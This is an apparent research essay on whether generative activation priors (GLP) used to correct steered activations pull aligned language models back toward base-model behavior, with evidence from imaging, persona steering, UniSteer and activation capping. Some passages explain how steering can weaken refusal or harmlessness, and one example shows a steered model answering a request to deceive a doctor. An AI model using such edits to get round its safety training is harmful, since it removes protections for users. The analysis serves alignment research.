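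Hosseini and Huang (2026), in *Error Analysis of Bayesian Inverse Problems with Generative Priors*, prove a similar bound for priors learned by generative models, including flow matching. They measure the difference between two distributions by how far probability must move to turn one into the other. They explain that the prior has the most influence when the measurement is only weakly or mildly informative. At t = 0.5, the measurement is weakly or mildly informative in every direction with s below 1, because the noise there is larger than the normal variation.

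These results allow a wrong prior to have a large effect without proving that it will. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance*, prove a result that points the other way. They model the prior as M clusters of equal spread and the measurement as m numbers. Suppose that no cluster has more than C times the weight of another, and that the best-fitting cluster beats every other by at least δ₀ per number measured. Then the probability of choosing the wrong cluster is at most

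C · M · exp(−δ₀m)

This bound decreases very quickly as m grows. In the two-mode example, C is 999 and M is 2. If the two centers differ by 0.1 in each of 4,096 numbers, and the measurement is at the aligned center with t = 0.5, the bound is about 0.00015. The combined evidence from many small differences outweighs a prior that favors the base mode by 999 to 1.

Sprungk finds that posteriors can become more sensitive to the prior as the data become more informative. This is compatible with Jia and colleagues' result, despite the apparent conflict, because the two allow different errors in the prior. Sprungk's bound covers any change to the prior, including the removal of a whole group of states. Jia and colleagues assume that every cluster keeps a reasonable share of the weight and ask whether the evidence can overcome errors in those shares. Much of the case for a pull toward the base model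 therefore depends on whether GLP's prior gives aligned states too little weight or almost none, which has to be measured.

Researchers could also test for the pull without knowing the prior's weights. *Plug-and-Play Posterior Sampling under Mismatched Measurement and Prior Models* (2023) bounds the difference between two samplers' outputs in terms of the difference between their denoisers. Researchers could fit a second GLP to an aligned model's activations during conversation, give both GLPs the same blended activations and compare the predicted velocities. If the velocities agreed, the choice of reference data would matter little for those activations.

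### Wrong priors in imaging

Researchers have long used generative priors to restore images, and have documented what happens when the prior does not suit the subject. The best-known case is *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020), which turns a very small photograph of a face into a large, sharp one. It searches the possible outputs of StyleGAN, a face generator, for a realistic face that matches the input when shrunk to the same size. Many different faces meet this condition. In the paper's most extreme setting, each input pixel stands for 4,096 output pixels, so the generator has to supply almost all the detail.

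*Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (2020) reports that PULSE changed the apparent race of 76.4% of Black faces, 34.3% of Asian faces and 0.5% of white faces. Menon and colleagues looked for the cause, but searching a different region of StyleGAN's input space or starting the search from many different points had no apparent effect. PULSE found a matching face somewhat less often for Black people (79.2%) than for white people (83.4%), but this difference was too small to be the main explanation. They concluded that the bias probably came from StyleGAN, citing an analysis in which 72.6% of its faces were white and 10.1% were Black.

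Later experiments changed the training data directly. *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024) compared several methods trained on an unbalanced set of faces and on a balanced one. When the methods were trained on the unbalanced set, almost all the reconstructed faces looked white. When trained on the balanced set, two diffusion methods produced most groups at roughly equal rates, although Black faces remained rare. This is good evidence that the reference data can determine what a correction fills in.

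The method also mattered. PULSE stayed biased even with balanced data, producing mostly Southeast Asian and Latino faces and no white ones. It accepts any realistic face that fits the input instead of sampling from the posterior, so its errors need not reflect the prior's proportions. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) reports better results with a generator trained on 50% cats, where PULSE appeared to meet the paper's fairness criteria except when the input was a single pixel. GLP does not search for a match as PULSE does, so the 76.4% figure does not indicate how large any effect on activations would be.

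Mismatched priors can also work very well. Jia and colleagues restored photographs of faces with many pixels hidden at random, using a diffusion model trained only on bedrooms. Their method scored 32.8 decibels on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 32.0 for a widely used method with a full-strength face model. Replacing the bedroom model with a face model improved their method's score by only one decibel. Early in the process, the image looked like a room with straight edges, then gradually turned into the right face.

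They explain this partly by the many visible pixels, which determine what the image shows, and partly by neighboring pixels being related in much the same way in bedrooms and faces. Similarly, *FB-GDM* (2026) used a face model to sharpen 30 blurred ImageNet photographs of other subjects and found no face-like features in the results.

The bedroom result depends on having enough information in the input. When Jia and colleagues hid one large square of a church photograph instead of scattered pixels, a face model filled the gap with something that resembled a face. The surrounding pixels held too little information about the missing region, so the model filled it in from its prior. Mismatched priors also failed at enlarging very small images. Those inputs had only 768 numbers, compared with about 60,000 when 70% of the pixels were hidden at random.

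A correction at t = 0.5 resembles both situations. GLP measures all 4,096 numbers, and directions with a large s remain clear, like the scattered pixels. Along directions with a very small s, noise hides almost everything, as in the missing square. Whether an aligned model is more like the restored face or the damaged church depends on which of these directions carry the differences between aligned and base behavior. The other part of Jia and colleagues' explanation may not apply to activations at all, because their numbers have no spatial neighbors.

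In these examples, someone could compare the result with the original. Wang and Bouman (2026), in *When the Prior Is Wrong*, studied the black hole M87*, for which no original image exists. Astronomers had reconstructed its image using a prior trained on physical simulations. When Wang and Bouman widened the prior to allow an extra compact patch of light, the data from all four days of observation supported such a patch southwest of the ring. It may be material flowing out in a jet, although other errors in the prior could also explain the mismatch. The stricter prior had produced a plausible image without the patch.

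If correction made an assistant more like its base model, the error would be hard to notice because the text could still read well. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes visibly implausible artifacts from plausible details that the measurement does not support. Repetitive text from a steered model is like an implausible artifact, and a fluency score will detect it. A shift toward base-model behavior would be closer to an unsupported detail, and it could raise the fluency score.

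### From activations to outputs

The calculations so far concern activations at a single layer, while the claim being tested is about behavior. Correction changes the activation at layer 15 of Llama 8B, but every later layer still has the aligned model's weights. Those layers also receive information from other tokens, including any whose activations GLP has not corrected, and may rebuild part of what the correction removed.

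The effect on the output also need not be proportional to how much of a component correction removes. A model might refuse a request as long as some component exceeds a threshold. Correction could then halve that component without changing the answer, or reduce it by a tenth and turn a refusal into compliance. If GLP did make an activation fully typical of the base model, the aligned model's later layers would process a state that may have been rare in post-training. The output might then resemble the base model's, or neither model's.

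The Bayesian argument makes predictions that researchers could test on outputs. If it is right, correction should move an aligned model toward the base model even when the steering coefficient is zero. The movement should grow with the noise level and be largest for behaviors that depend on directions with little variation in the reference data. It would count against the argument if outputs moved toward the base model only after strong steering, and no more than the repair of broken text would explain.

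## The case that correction only removes damage

Researchers who build correction methods usually describe them as repairs. Luo and colleagues write that GLP moves a steered activation back onto the manifold "while preserving the intended semantic content". If so, a user can steer harder and get more of the desired trait at the same fluency.

*A Coin Flip Per Token* takes the same view of its own safeguards against drift. It applies the same steering with and without them, and concludes that the gains in fluency don't come from "any weakening of the steering signal". This doesn't follow, because two runs can start with the same edit and still differ in how much of it reaches the later layers.

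The weekday experiment in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* supports this case better. Moving an activation along the fitted curve from Monday to Thursday shifted the model's answers smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday. Moving it along a straight line made the answers jump between days that are not neighbors. Staying near normal activations therefore preserved the meaning of the edit, at least for a simple concept with a known order.

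### Steering strength against fluency

The main evidence for GLP is a set of Pareto frontiers. Luo and colleagues steered a model at many coefficients and scored the resulting text on how strongly it shows the target concept and how fluent it is. The frontier consists of the points that no other coefficient beats on both scores. Correction expands the frontier if it gives more of the concept at the same fluency. Comparing frontiers is fairer than comparing single coefficients, because a corrected model usually needs a larger coefficient to reach the same fluency.

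| Edit | Model | Prompts | Outputs | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random SAE features | Llama 8B base | 5 instructions per feature | 2,500 | Language model, 0–2 |
| Evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas | Llama 8B Instruct | 20 questions per persona | 200 per persona | Language model, 0–100 |
| Positive sentiment | Llama 1B | 100 neutral openings | 100 per GLP version | Language model, 0–2 |
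| Positive and negative sentiment | Llama 8B base | 1,000 openings | 1,000 | Sentiment classifier and text likelihood |

Correction expanded the frontier for the SAE features, for all three personas and for both directions of sentiment.

The SAE experiment examined why steering with SAE features often fails. An SAE detects a feature with its encoder weights and writes it back with its decoder weights. The feature's description comes from the encoder, while the steering vector comes from the decoder. Steering might fail because the description doesn't match the vector, or because the vector moves the activation off-manifold. GLP's success suggests that moving off-manifold causes at least some of the failures.

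The two scores do not measure whether the output answers the request, as one example shows. The prompt asked for advice about a trip to Okinawa, and the feature represented changes in data or statistics. The uncorrected model recommended a suspension bridge, in confused prose. The corrected model continued the traveler's own message with questions about the temperature, which fits the feature better but no longer answers the request. Base models often continue prompts this way, so the example is not evidence of a pull toward base behavior. In an aligned model, though, the same change would be a move toward base behavior, and neither score would penalize it.

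### Personas in an aligned model

The persona experiment was the only one in which Luo and colleagues used a GLP fitted to a base model to correct an aligned model, so only that experiment could have shown a pull toward the base model. They generated ten answers to each question, each up to 128 tokens long, at coefficients from 0.2 to 5.

On their project page, Luo and colleagues compare corrected and uncorrected answers from an "evil" model at settings with the same fluency score, 34 out of 100. When asked about privacy, the corrected model gave a villain's monologue in which users are "like cattle led to slaughter", while the uncorrected model gave a shorter, vaguer answer. The low fluency score shows that the correction still left a lot of damage at this strength.

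The result is good evidence that an edit can survive correction in an aligned model. It is much weaker evidence against a pull toward the base model. Web text contains plenty of villains, flatterers and false claims, so a base model's normal activations should include states for all three traits.

A pull toward the base model could even make some of these edits look more successful. In the earlier invented example, post-training has raised the average along some direction from 0 to 2, and correction keeps 29% of any deviation from 0. If that direction represents harmlessness, an edit of −1 toward evil lowers the value to 1, and correction then lowers it to 0.29. The evil trait gets stronger because correction has removed some of the post-training, but a judge who scored only evil and fluency would record this as better steering.

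Sycophancy may be the most informative of the three traits. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the problems that fine-tuning often introduces. If Llama 8B Instruct is more sycophantic than its base model, a pull toward the base model should work against the sycophancy edit. The frontier still expanded, which counts modestly in favor of the repair view. But Luo and colleagues didn't score the base model on the same questions, so we don't know which model is more sycophantic.

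They also didn't test edits toward refusal, honesty or harmlessness. Post-training deliberately strengthens these traits, so the two views' predictions differ most for these edits. If correction only removes damage, it should help these edits as much as it helped the evil persona. If it pulls toward the base model, it should help them less or work against them.

### Better priors give better steering

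Luo and colleagues also tested whether better GLPs make better corrections. They trained GLPs with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters on Llama 1B and used versions from different points in training to correct positive-sentiment steering. They averaged the concept and fluency scores over coefficients that made the steering vector at least as long as a typical activation, where GLP helps most. The average score rose with training compute, closely tracking the fall in GLP's training loss.

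The concept and fluency scores also each improved. This is some of the best evidence for the repair view, because a correction that improved fluency only by weakening the edit should not also raise the concept score. The result suggests that a more accurate prior better separates the concept from the damage.

However, the experiment can't show what happens to an aligned model, because each GLP corrected the model that supplied its training data. When a GLP fitted to a base model corrects an aligned one, more training might make the GLP both better at removing damage and more precise in restoring base-model states.

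The sample was small too, with 100 completions of at most 20 tokens for each version.

### The later layers keep their aligned weights

About half of Llama 8B's layers come after the one that GLP corrects. Post-training adjusted those layers too, so they might still turn a base-like activation into an assistant's answer.

There is some evidence that models can recover from a change at one layer. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an attempt to make Gemma 3 models say that a caracara, a type of falcon, is an owl. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The post suggests that larger models may recall facts through circuits spread over more layers, which would make the facts harder to override. Similar redundancy could protect aligned behavior from a correction at one layer. But this was a quick test of one simple steering method. A commenter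 also suggested that larger models may instead have more complicated manifolds, so simple steering pushes activations off them more easily.

Later layers can also remove damage without a separate prior. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* describes a model whose layers keep only the largest entries of a sparse code, so they can discard unusual components that steering adds. The paper reports that, on GLP's test of concept against fluency, this model reaches a peak concept score of about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for an ordinary transformer, and loses fluency more slowly. This supports the idea that removing off-manifold components can leave the concept intact. Ordinary transformers such as Llama don't have this mechanism.

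Minder and colleagues tested more directly what later layers can restore. They ran 512 conversations through the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. At layer 13, in the middle of the network, they replaced the chat model's activations with the base model's for the same text, then ran the chat model's remaining layers. This replacement is equivalent to a complete pull toward the base model at that layer.

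The later layers did not fully restore the chat model's behavior. Minder and colleagues measured the remaining gap with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every next token the same probability. The gap was more than three times as large near the start of a response as over the whole response. Adding features from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained jointly on both models' activations, closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over the first nine tokens they scored. Much of what makes the chat model different is therefore already present in its middle-layer activations, especially at the start of a response.

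The mixed model's output was not compared with the base model's, so the later layers may still have restored much of the difference. Whether a correction pulls a model back toward base-model behavior may also depend on which tokens it covers. Keeping the chat model's activations only at the markers that separate turns reduced the gap about as much as adding the half of the chat features most specific to the chat model. A correction that skipped those markers might leave much of the aligned behavior intact.

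*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) found that a model's behavior can depend heavily on how earlier tokens were processed. Loos and Eberle trained three instruction-tuned models on 12 narrow tasks using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. When a language model generates text, it uses information about earlier tokens stored in its KV cache. Loos and Eberle gave each fine-tuned model a cache computed by the original model, so the new weights had to work from the original model's processing of the text.

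Habits such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests mostly disappeared, as did bad medical and financial advice, but sycophancy often persisted until more of the cache was replaced. Skills such as converting Hungarian spelling into sounds were much more robust. Refusal and honesty seem more like the habits than the skills, which is some evidence against the idea that aligned weights are enough.

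However, a cache swap is more drastic than GLP's correction because it replaces information at every layer, whereas GLP leaves everything before layer 15 unchanged. The fine-tuned models also relied less on their caches when Loos and Eberle used higher learning rates or trained all the weights. Developers usually post-train assistants far more heavily than this, so the later layers of a real assistant may preserve more of its behavior.

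The layer where the correction is applied could also matter. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied activations from the aligned version of Llama 3.2 1B into the base version, one layer at a time, using 80 pairs of better and worse answers. The base model's preference for the better answers rose most when the activations came from the middle layers, peaking around layer 8. Luo and colleagues' GLP for Llama 1B works at layer 7, so it may act close to where alignment has the most effect. But Chaudhury found little effect in the late layers, which is odd because copying the full activations near the end of the network should carry over almost everything the aligned model has computed. The result deserves little weight until someone explains this discrepancy.

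Taken together, these experiments suggest that the later layers would weaken a pull toward the base model but not cancel it.

### Average web activations are not base-model behavior

GLP is unconditional, so it pulls the activations for every text toward the same overall distribution of web activations rather than toward the base model's activation for that text.

The bell-curve model from the previous section can show when the two coincide. Suppose that, for a given text, the base model's activation along some direction is b and the aligned model's is b + δ, where δ is a constant shift from post-training. Across web text, b has mean 0 and standard deviation s. Before correction, the squared distance between the two models' activations is δ². After correction, its average over texts and noise is

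r²δ² + 2(1 − r)s²

where r is the retention factor. The first term is what remains of the shift. The second is the error that correction introduces by losing information about the particular text. Correction therefore brings the aligned model's activation closer to the base model's only if

|δ| > s√(2 / (1 + r))

The square root always lies between 1 and about 1.4, so post-training has to shift the activation by more than roughly one standard deviation of its values in web text.

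At t = 0.5, in a direction with s = 1 and a shift of 0.2, correction increases the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the models from 0.2 to 0.78. It therefore moves the aligned model away from what the base model would compute for that text. With s = 0.3 and a shift of 2, as in the earlier example, correction reduces the distance from 2 to 0.68.

The objection therefore holds for small shifts along directions that vary a lot, where correction mostly blurs information about the context, but not for large, constant shifts along directions that hardly vary in web text. An assistant's habits could produce such shifts if they affect its activations in much the same way on every topic. These distances are between activations, though, and the later layers determine how much the outputs change.

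### Sentiment in both directions

If GLP had a strong bias toward cheerful text, it would help positive steering and hurt negative steering. Luo and colleagues found that it helped both, which is reasonable evidence against a large one-way bias in sentiment. They scored sentiment from 1 to 5 with a classifier and measured fluency by how probable the text was under the same Llama 8B base model.

It provides much less evidence about shrinkage. A prior centered on neutral text would weaken positive and negative edits equally, and both frontiers could still expand if the gain in fluency were large enough. Sentiment also varies widely on the web, so the retention factor for these edits is probably high.

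In one of the published examples, correction does seem to remove the effect of steering along with the damage. The prompt was about a government announcing plans. With positive steering alone, the model wrote "1,000" followed by a long string of zeros. With correction, it wrote about a 1,000-kilometer railway line, which is coherent but hardly positive.

If this test is applied to an aligned model, a pull toward base-model behavior could also count as an improvement in fluency, because the fluency score is higher for text to which the base model assigns high probability.

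A two-way test on an aligned model would be more informative if it used a trait that post-training had changed, such as willingness to refuse. Researchers could steer the model toward and away from refusal, with and without correction, and have a judge score fluency. If correction only repairs damage, it should improve the trade-off between steering strength and fluency in both directions. If it pulls the model toward base-model behavior, it should help more with steering away from refusal and might make steering toward refusal worse.

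## The case that the bias depends on the reference data

A correction step moves activations toward a reference distribution, which doesn't have to come from a base model processing web pages. On this middle view, every correction favors some states over others, and the choice of reference data determines which ones. A pull toward the base model would then result from how Luo and colleagues trained GLP, and different data could weaken or remove it.

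The bell-curve model shows how much the choice can matter. The earlier examples assumed reference data with an average of 0. If the average is m instead, correction moves a value h, on average, to

m + r(h − m)

where r is the retention factor. In the one with r = 0.29, base-model reference data lowered the aligned model's unedited average from 2 to 0.57. With data from the aligned model in conversation, m is 2 and the average stays at 2. An equal mixture of the two would form two groups. If GLP learned both, about five in six activations at the aligned average would stay in their own group at t = 0.5, and the average would fall only to about 1.7.

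### What each method treats as normal

The table compares GLP with three methods mentioned earlier and with activation capping, which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues designed to keep a model in its assistant persona (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026).

| Method | Reference model | Reference texts | What the method can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLP | Base model | Web pages | The whole activation |
| UniSteer | The aligned model it steers | Labeled replies, from harmless to evil | The whole activation |
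| Manifold steering | The model it steers | Short questions about one concept | 64 directions |
| In-Distribution Steering | The aligned model it steers | Prompts on which the model shows the target behavior | The length of the edit |
| Activation capping | The aligned model it steers | Replies as an assistant and in 275 other roles | One direction per layer |

GLP is the only one of the five methods that takes its reference data from a different model. It also uses the most general texts, and there is some evidence that the choice of texts matters more than the choice of model checkpoint. How much of the activation a method can change also matters, because a method that edits only one direction leaves the other 4,095 unchanged.

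### A prior that takes a description

*UniSteer* fits a flow model to activations, as GLP does, but its network also receives a written description such as "Be helpful", the layer, and the token's position. The roughly 270,000 training examples include examples of personas such as evil or sycophantic, examples of specific concepts or formatting rules, and text from collections of helpful and harmless replies. A separate flow for each of three aligned models learns what that model's activations look like when the text fits the description.

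An edit runs the flow backward under one description and forward under another:

â = F(τ→1)[ F(1→τ)[a; source]; target ]

Time runs in the opposite direction to GLP's, so 1 is a clean activation and 0 is pure noise. The inner step moves the activation a toward noise under the source description, stopping at time τ. The outer step moves it back to a clean activation â under the target description. The persona and truthfulness tests used τ = 0.5.

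GLP adds random noise, which destroys information, whereas this procedure adds none. If the two descriptions are identical, the outer step reverses the inner one, so the round trip leaves any activation, including an unedited one, unchanged apart from numerical error.

With different descriptions, the bell-curve model gives a simple answer. Suppose that the two groups of activations have the same spread along some direction and averages m_source and m_target. The edit then adds

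(1 − r)(m_target − m_source)

With τ = 0.5, UniSteer adds 71% of the difference between the groups when s = 0.3, but only 5% when s = 3. It therefore has its strongest effect along the directions that separate the two groups cleanly.

Some of those directions may be unrelated to the described behavior. If the "evil" replies in the training set also happened to be short, the edit would tend to shorten answers. The bias now comes from the labeled examples rather than web text, and it may be easier to find and fix there.

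This calculation leaves out guidance, which UniSteer uses to strengthen its edits. Guidance multiplies the difference between the velocity with the description and the velocity without it. In the bell-curve model, a guidance scale of 8 aims for a point eight times as far from the overall average as the target group is. The scales tried ranged from about 8 to 30 in the persona tests and from 50 to 70 in the concept tests. A strongly guided edit could therefore leave the activation manifold, even though the flow learned from the right model. On one test of instruction following, no guidance scale improved the largest model's results. The paper suggests that editing can disturb a model that already follows instructions.

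The main results compare UniSteer with four other steering methods, including ordinary steering with an averaged vector. The persona score runs from 0 to 100 and covers evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The truthfulness score is the percentage of answers that are both true and informative.

| Aligned model | Persona: unedited | Persona: best other method | Persona: UniSteer | Truthfulness: unedited | Truthfulness: best other method | Truthfulness: UniSteer |
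|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.4 | 67.3 | 72.0 | 64.0 | 72.5 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4.1 | 54.7 | 77.7 | 54.4 | 73.9 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.1 | 80.7 | 81.8 | 85.9 | 87.7 | 90.8 |

The persona averages leave out any answer with a coherence score of 40 or less, so they do not show how often steering made the text incoherent. The truthfulness results are more relevant because Luo and colleagues did not test any edits toward honesty. UniSteer raised truthfulness in all three models, which shows that a generative model of activations can push an aligned model further in an intended direction.

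The results do not show that the choice of reference data was responsible. *UniSteer* cites GLP but does not compare its method with it, although Luo and colleagues had fitted GLPs to layer 7 of Llama 1B, the same layer that UniSteer edits in the aligned version. Even that comparison would not isolate the effect of the reference data, because UniSteer also uses descriptions and guidance and adds no noise. A cleaner test would train the same flow twice on the same replies, once with the base model's activations and once with the aligned model's, and compare the edited outputs.

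The reference data also falls short of normal assistant behavior because the aligned models only read replies from existing datasets. A model's activations while reading someone else's harmful reply may differ from its activations while writing its own.

### Curves fitted to one concept

Manifold steering uses a much smaller reference set. For weekdays, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* used 49 questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The procedure compresses Llama 8B's activations to 64 dimensions, averages those that share an answer, and draws a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. An edit moves the activation along this curve and leaves the other 4,032 dimensions unchanged, so at that layer it preserves whatever they contribute to the model's behavior as an assistant.

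The paper adds up how far the model's outputs stray from their usual pattern over the whole path. The total was 0.34 along the weekday curve and 0.93 along a straight line. Across four tasks, the total was lower along the curve by a factor of 2.8 on average.

However, the comparison also favors the curve because straight-line steering replaced the entire activation, including the 4,032 dimensions that manifold steering preserves. The two routes therefore share their endpoints only within the 64-dimensional space, and some of the improvement may come from keeping the rest of the prompt's information. A separate experiment avoids this problem by searching for activations that make the outputs change naturally from one day to another. The resulting path followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42. The curve itself therefore seems to matter,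 although the fit for people's ages was weaker, at 0.47.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, illustrate how reference data determines what an edit preserves. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a long list of random numbers, and the model estimated their average and spread. They edited its activations to move the predicted average from 300 toward 700. A straight-line edit made the predictions much more spread out by the time their average reached 500, while an edit along a fitted curve kept the spread much closer to its original value of 100.

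The curve preserved the spread because every list used to fit it had a spread of 100. Lists with a spread of 20 would presumably have produced a curve that narrowed the predictions. For an aligned model, the equivalent would be to fit a curve for one trait using only conversations in which the model behaves well in other respects.

It is unknown whether such a curve exists for the traits that matter here, such as refusal and sycophancy. The manifold steering paper leaves both to future work and notes that their structure may be harder to infer from outputs. A refusal can take many forms, whereas weekdays have a known order and a one-word answer.

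Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, tried to relax these requirements. Their method learns distances between activations from the model's output probabilities, so it needs neither labeled averages nor a known order, though it still needs a fixed list of answer tokens. It steered the model to the intended answer on all four tasks. For weekdays and months, its paths were more natural than those of earlier methods, but they were less natural for letters and ages, which have many more possible answers.

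### Limiting the edit

In-Distribution Steering does not correct an activation after the edit. It chooses the coefficient so that the edited activation passes the 95% test described earlier:

α = the largest value for which d(h + αv) ≤ d₀.₉₅

Here d is the distance from activations on prompts that show the target behavior, and d₀.₉₅ is the test's cutoff. The method solves a quadratic equation for each token and layer. If no coefficient passes the test, it uses the one that minimizes d.

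This method cannot pull a model toward the reference data the way GLP can, because it only adds a multiple of the steering vector v and leaves components orthogonal to v unchanged. The reference data determines only the size of that multiple.

Taking the largest permitted coefficient puts the edited activation exactly on the test's boundary whenever the test can be passed, farther out than 95% of normal activations. Each edited activation is plausible on its own, but a text in which every token's activation sits on the boundary is not typical. The test also covers only the directions that together account for 40% of the variance, so it cannot detect damage in the other directions.

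Vogels and colleagues tested the method on six aligned models. For open-ended answers, it had the best average rank for steering among the four settings compared, but the third-best for perplexity. On harmful and harmless requests, it produced the target behavior in 63% to 99% of the answers that had lacked it. Ordinary steering with a fixed coefficient of 1 was nearly as effective on that task, and its text had lower perplexity in all six models. A good fixed coefficient can evidently achieve much of the same effect, although a coefficient of 1 did poorly on the other two open-ended tasks.

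A worked example of In-Distribution Steering shows that staying in distribution does not guarantee safe output. The goal was to make the model answer a request it should refuse, from someone who wanted to deceive a doctor into prescribing amphetamines. MERA produced gibberish, while In-Distribution Steering produced a fluent list of symptoms to report. The in-distribution limit kept the text coherent but did nothing for safety, because the reference data consisted of prompts that the model answers.

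### Capping the assistant persona

Activation capping deliberately uses the assistant as its reference. Lu and colleagues had models answer 240 questions both as themselves and in 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and jester. They took the average activation for the default assistant and subtracted the average for responses in which the model fully adopted a role. The difference is the Assistant Axis, a direction that measures how much the model is acting as its usual self.

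The cap applies only to activations that fall too low on this axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − c, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along it, and c is the cap. If c is 3 and the position is 5, the minimum is 0 and the activation stays the same. If the position is 1, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the position to 3.

GLP would shrink a deviation in either direction, while the cap corrects only movement away from the assistant persona. The cap would not change an edit that pushed the model further toward that persona. It would probably weaken an edit toward an evil persona, though Lu and colleagues did not combine capping with other steering.

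Lu and colleagues tested the cap on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, using prompts that ask the model to adopt a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. The best setting applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. It cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without the cap, these prompts had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the models studied, so a 60% cut would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of attempts successful. They also chose the best setting using the same tests, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

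The cap also helped in ordinary conversation. In one simulated exchange, Llama gradually lost its assistant persona and eventually endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it identified the messages as signs of serious distress.

This is the best evidence that an activation-level constraint can favor aligned behavior when its designers choose the reference for that purpose. But the cap is a much simpler operation than GLP's correction, and nobody used it to repair the damage from a strong edit. It is also hard to tell how strict the cap is. Lu and colleagues set it at the 25th percentile of 912,000 responses, most of them in other roles, and report that the average assistant response lies at about the same point. That is surprisingly low, because the axis is defined so that the average assistant response scores above the average role.

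The cap also has its own bias. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A cap based on that distance restrains both, so a user who wants a harmless character may get a more reserved one.

Favoring the assistant can still mean favoring something that base models already have. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models toward the assistant end of the axis, the models more often described themselves in supportive and professional roles, such as therapist or consultant. They concluded that the assistant persona draws mainly on helpful human characters from pre-training, and that post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI.

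### What the remedies cost

Fitting GLP to an aligned model in conversation would preserve that model's faults as well as its virtues, though it seems the most direct remedy. Suppose that post-training has made a model sycophantic, with an average of 2 along some direction, and someone applies an edit of −1 to reduce this. If the reference data also averages 2 and r is 0.29, correction moves the value from 1 back up to 1.71, removing 71% of the improvement, just as a base-model prior could remove 71% of a safety edit.

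Aligned models have many faults that a manifold-restoring intervention could preserve. In the UniSteer tests, the unedited Llama 3.2 1B gave a true and informative answer only 64% of the time. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed close to the assistant persona in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. A prior fitted to a broad sample of conversations would treat some of that drift as normal.

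Someone could filter out the bad conversations or give the prior a description of the behavior to favor, but both require labeled examples. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how many a general method might need. They trained a flow that takes a written description and changes activations so that the model writes text to match. The flow learns directly from example replies, without a model of normal activations. They tested it on concepts absent from its training data.

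The flow's performance rose with every increase in the number of training concepts, from 9 to 16,000. On Gemma 2 2B, it needed somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts to overtake simply asking for the concept in the prompt. With all 16,000, it scored 1.02 out of 2, compared with 0.76 for prompting. On the 9B model its lead was much smaller, at 1.11 to 1.09. Steering toward one known behavior should need far less data. Vogels and colleagues fit a separate reference distribution for each behavior, but this approach doesn't help with a fault that nobody has thought to label.

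The easiest remedy is to keep the web-text prior and correct less. This needs no new data, but it leaves more of the damage and, in the bell-curve model, makes the correction less selective. If the edit lies along a direction with s = 1 and the damage along one with s = 0.1, lowering t from 0.5 to 0.2 increases what remains of the edit by about a third but nearly quadruples the remaining damage.

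## Does a prior fitted to web text cover an aligned model's states?

Whether GLP needs different reference data depends on how well its current data covers an aligned model's states. Luo and colleagues seem to have published the only direct test. Most other evidence comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### GLP's transfer test

Luo and colleagues ran the reconstruction test described earlier on both the base and aligned versions of Llama 8B. They tested both versions with the same GLP and SAE, which had been fitted to the base model. The text was 2,048 passages of up to 128 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

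| Loss added by reconstruction, on web text | Base model | Aligned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLP | 0.0513 | 0.0860 | 0.0347 |
| SAE | 0.1976 | 0.2224 | 0.0248 |

An added loss of 0.0860 means that the aligned model gives the correct next token about 8% less probability, on average, than it would with its own activations, compared with 5% less for the base model. Luo and colleagues call the difference minor, and GLP adds far less loss than the SAE on both models. But switching to the aligned model raised GLP's added loss by two-thirds and the SAE's by only an eighth. This is plausibly because GLP has to fill in whatever the noise hides, and its prior fits the aligned model less well. The test also cannot rule out that the aligned model is more sensitive to small errors at layer 15.

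Both of GLP's figures come from web pages, so they don't reflect the mismatch between web text and conversation. No published test seems to measure how well GLP reconstructs an aligned model's activations in conversation, which is where people use aligned models.

The test also skipped special tokens, such as the start-of-document marker. In a conversation, these include the markers between turns. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the features specific to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B fire mainly on these turn markers. GLP's training data should include almost no activations from them.

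Another weakness of using loss on web text to measure coverage is that moving an aligned model toward its base model could lower the loss. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this. It studies models fine-tuned on a single topic, such as false facts about baking cakes. In three of these models, the researchers found a direction along which fine-tuning had shifted the activations, and they reset each activation's position along that direction to its value in the model before fine-tuning. All three models then predicted the fine-tuning documents less well. The Qwen and Llama models predicted ordinary web text better, while the Gemma model predicted it slightly worse, though replacing other directions in that model did about as much harm.

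GLP's added loss of 0.0860 could therefore be the sum of two effects. Lost information would raise the loss, while a partial return to base-model states might lower it.

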